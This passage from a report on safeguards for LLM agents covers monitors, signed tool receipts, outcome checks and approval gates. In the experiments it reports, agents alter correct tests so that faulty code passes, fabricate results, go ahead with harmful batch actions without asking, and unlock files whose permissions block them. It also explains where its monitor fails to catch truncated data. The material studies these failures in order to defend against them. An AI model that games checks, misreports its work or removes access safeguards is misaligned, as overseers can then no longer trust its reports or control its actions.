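An agent whose answer is rejected receives advice and can revise the answer once, which limits the harm from a mistaken rejection. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, also supervises the run. Once an error has appeared, the supervisor reviews every later step and can advise the agent up to five times.

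| Outcome (% of runs with a fault) | No monitor | Monitor without step 4 | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Reported failure or gave no result | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |

The two Llama models gained most, with correct answers rising from 19 to 39 per cent for the smaller one and from 33 to 55 per cent for the larger. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The middle column apparently still includes the supervisor's advice, so the results don't show how much the code checks would achieve alone. Some of the improvement may come from a strong agent helping a weak one.

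The check for matching values rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in a tool output, so an answer with one real figure and one invented figure can pass. The recalculation also misread some tasks that asked for a converted total and rejected correct answers.

The monitor usually misses truncated data. In the revenue task, the agent received only half of the rows, and recalculating from them gives the same wrong total of 32,000 dollars, so the answer passes. The supervisor doesn't help either, because it starts only after an error, and a truncated result doesn't produce one. In 224 of 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted. Fabrication in these runs fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent with the full monitor, and was 40.7 per cent without step 4. Catching this error requires information from outside the truncated result, such as a separate count of the rows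 in the table.

The full monitor made 6.4 extra model calls per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps. Nearly all of these calls came from the supervisor, since the final check needs at most one. At the measured rates, preventing one fabrication took about 100 extra calls, and gaining one correct answer took about 60. Every run in this comparison was supposed to contain a fault. In ordinary use the supervisor would be idle most of the time, so the monitor should make fewer extra calls per run.

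*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a less resource-intensive way to catch agents reporting work they didn't do. The software that runs the tools creates a signed receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and codes that identify the exact input and output. It also extracts facts such as names, prices and dates. If the agent reports sending fourteen reminders but there are only eleven receipts from the email tool, the report is false. The receipts also expose altered counts and results that the agent left out. They can't expose a wrong tool result, because the receipt records whatever the tool returned.

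Developers can prevent copying errors by having ordinary software, rather than the model, display the data. In Hoang's travel agent, displaying flights this way roughly doubled the share of replies that were entirely right, although the model can still choose the wrong filter.

### Checking and approving actions

Some errors show up only in the system that the agent has changed. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment, compares the final database with the correct one. Nobody has the correct database in advance for a real task, but a company can still check parts of the result, such as whether the sent folder contains fourteen reminders or the archive has as many files as the original folder. These checks catch a false report of success whatever its cause, but they don't show whether the amounts in the emails are right. They also happen after the agent has acted, so they can't stop an email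 from going to a stranger.

An agent must not be able to alter the tests used to check its work. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents with notes from earlier repairs often altered a correct test so that it no longer caught a fault. In 79 per cent of these cases they changed the expected result to match the faulty output, and in another 20 per cent they changed the input to one that the fault didn't affect. With notes from ten repair sessions, no Claude model deleted a test, so software that only checks for missing tests would have found nothing wrong. For the access check that gave unknown users administrator rights, 30 of the 33 altered tests required that an unknown user be able to delete, so these tests would fail if someone later repaired the access check.

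The safest time to intervene in an irreversible action is just before it happens. Leaving the agent to decide when to ask is unreliable, because a note from a minor chore was often enough to make agents stop asking. It is also unsafe to assume that an earlier review covers every item. In 47 of the tasks that Liang and colleagues designed, the agent had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. About 83 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking, whether it had its own notes or only the transcript of the earlier session.

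A rule built into the tool doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If the payment tool requires a person's approval, it won't run without it, whatever the agent has written in its notes. The approval request should show the actual recipient and amount from the tool call, because the agent's own description may be wrong. A person who has to approve many routine emails may stop reading them, which is a reason to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

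Changing access rights belongs on that list. Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions on 24 tasks in which the system refused access to it, and DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. The researchers had locked the files to create a fault, but a company may lock a file to protect it, and an agent that unlocks such a file removes a safeguard to finish its task.

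### Self-correction without outside evidence

The simplest remedy is to have the agent review its own work, but this can make results worse. Kaynar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, which found that models often make their answers worse when they try to correct them without outside information. They also cite ReliabilityBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents that reflected on their failures coped less well with a combination of stresses than agents that simply reasoned and acted.

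Self-review can do harm because the agent may also doubt and change correct answers. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right. It then doubts half of its 20 wrong answers and a quarter of its 80 right ones, and changes every answer it doubts. If it fixes half of the ten wrong answers it changes, it gains five correct answers but loses 20, and its score falls from 80 to 65. Review helps only if the agent can tell its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, and an agent that has accepted a wrong figure has already failed to do that once. If it added up the rows of a truncated table, rereading them and repeating the addition will produce the same wrong total.
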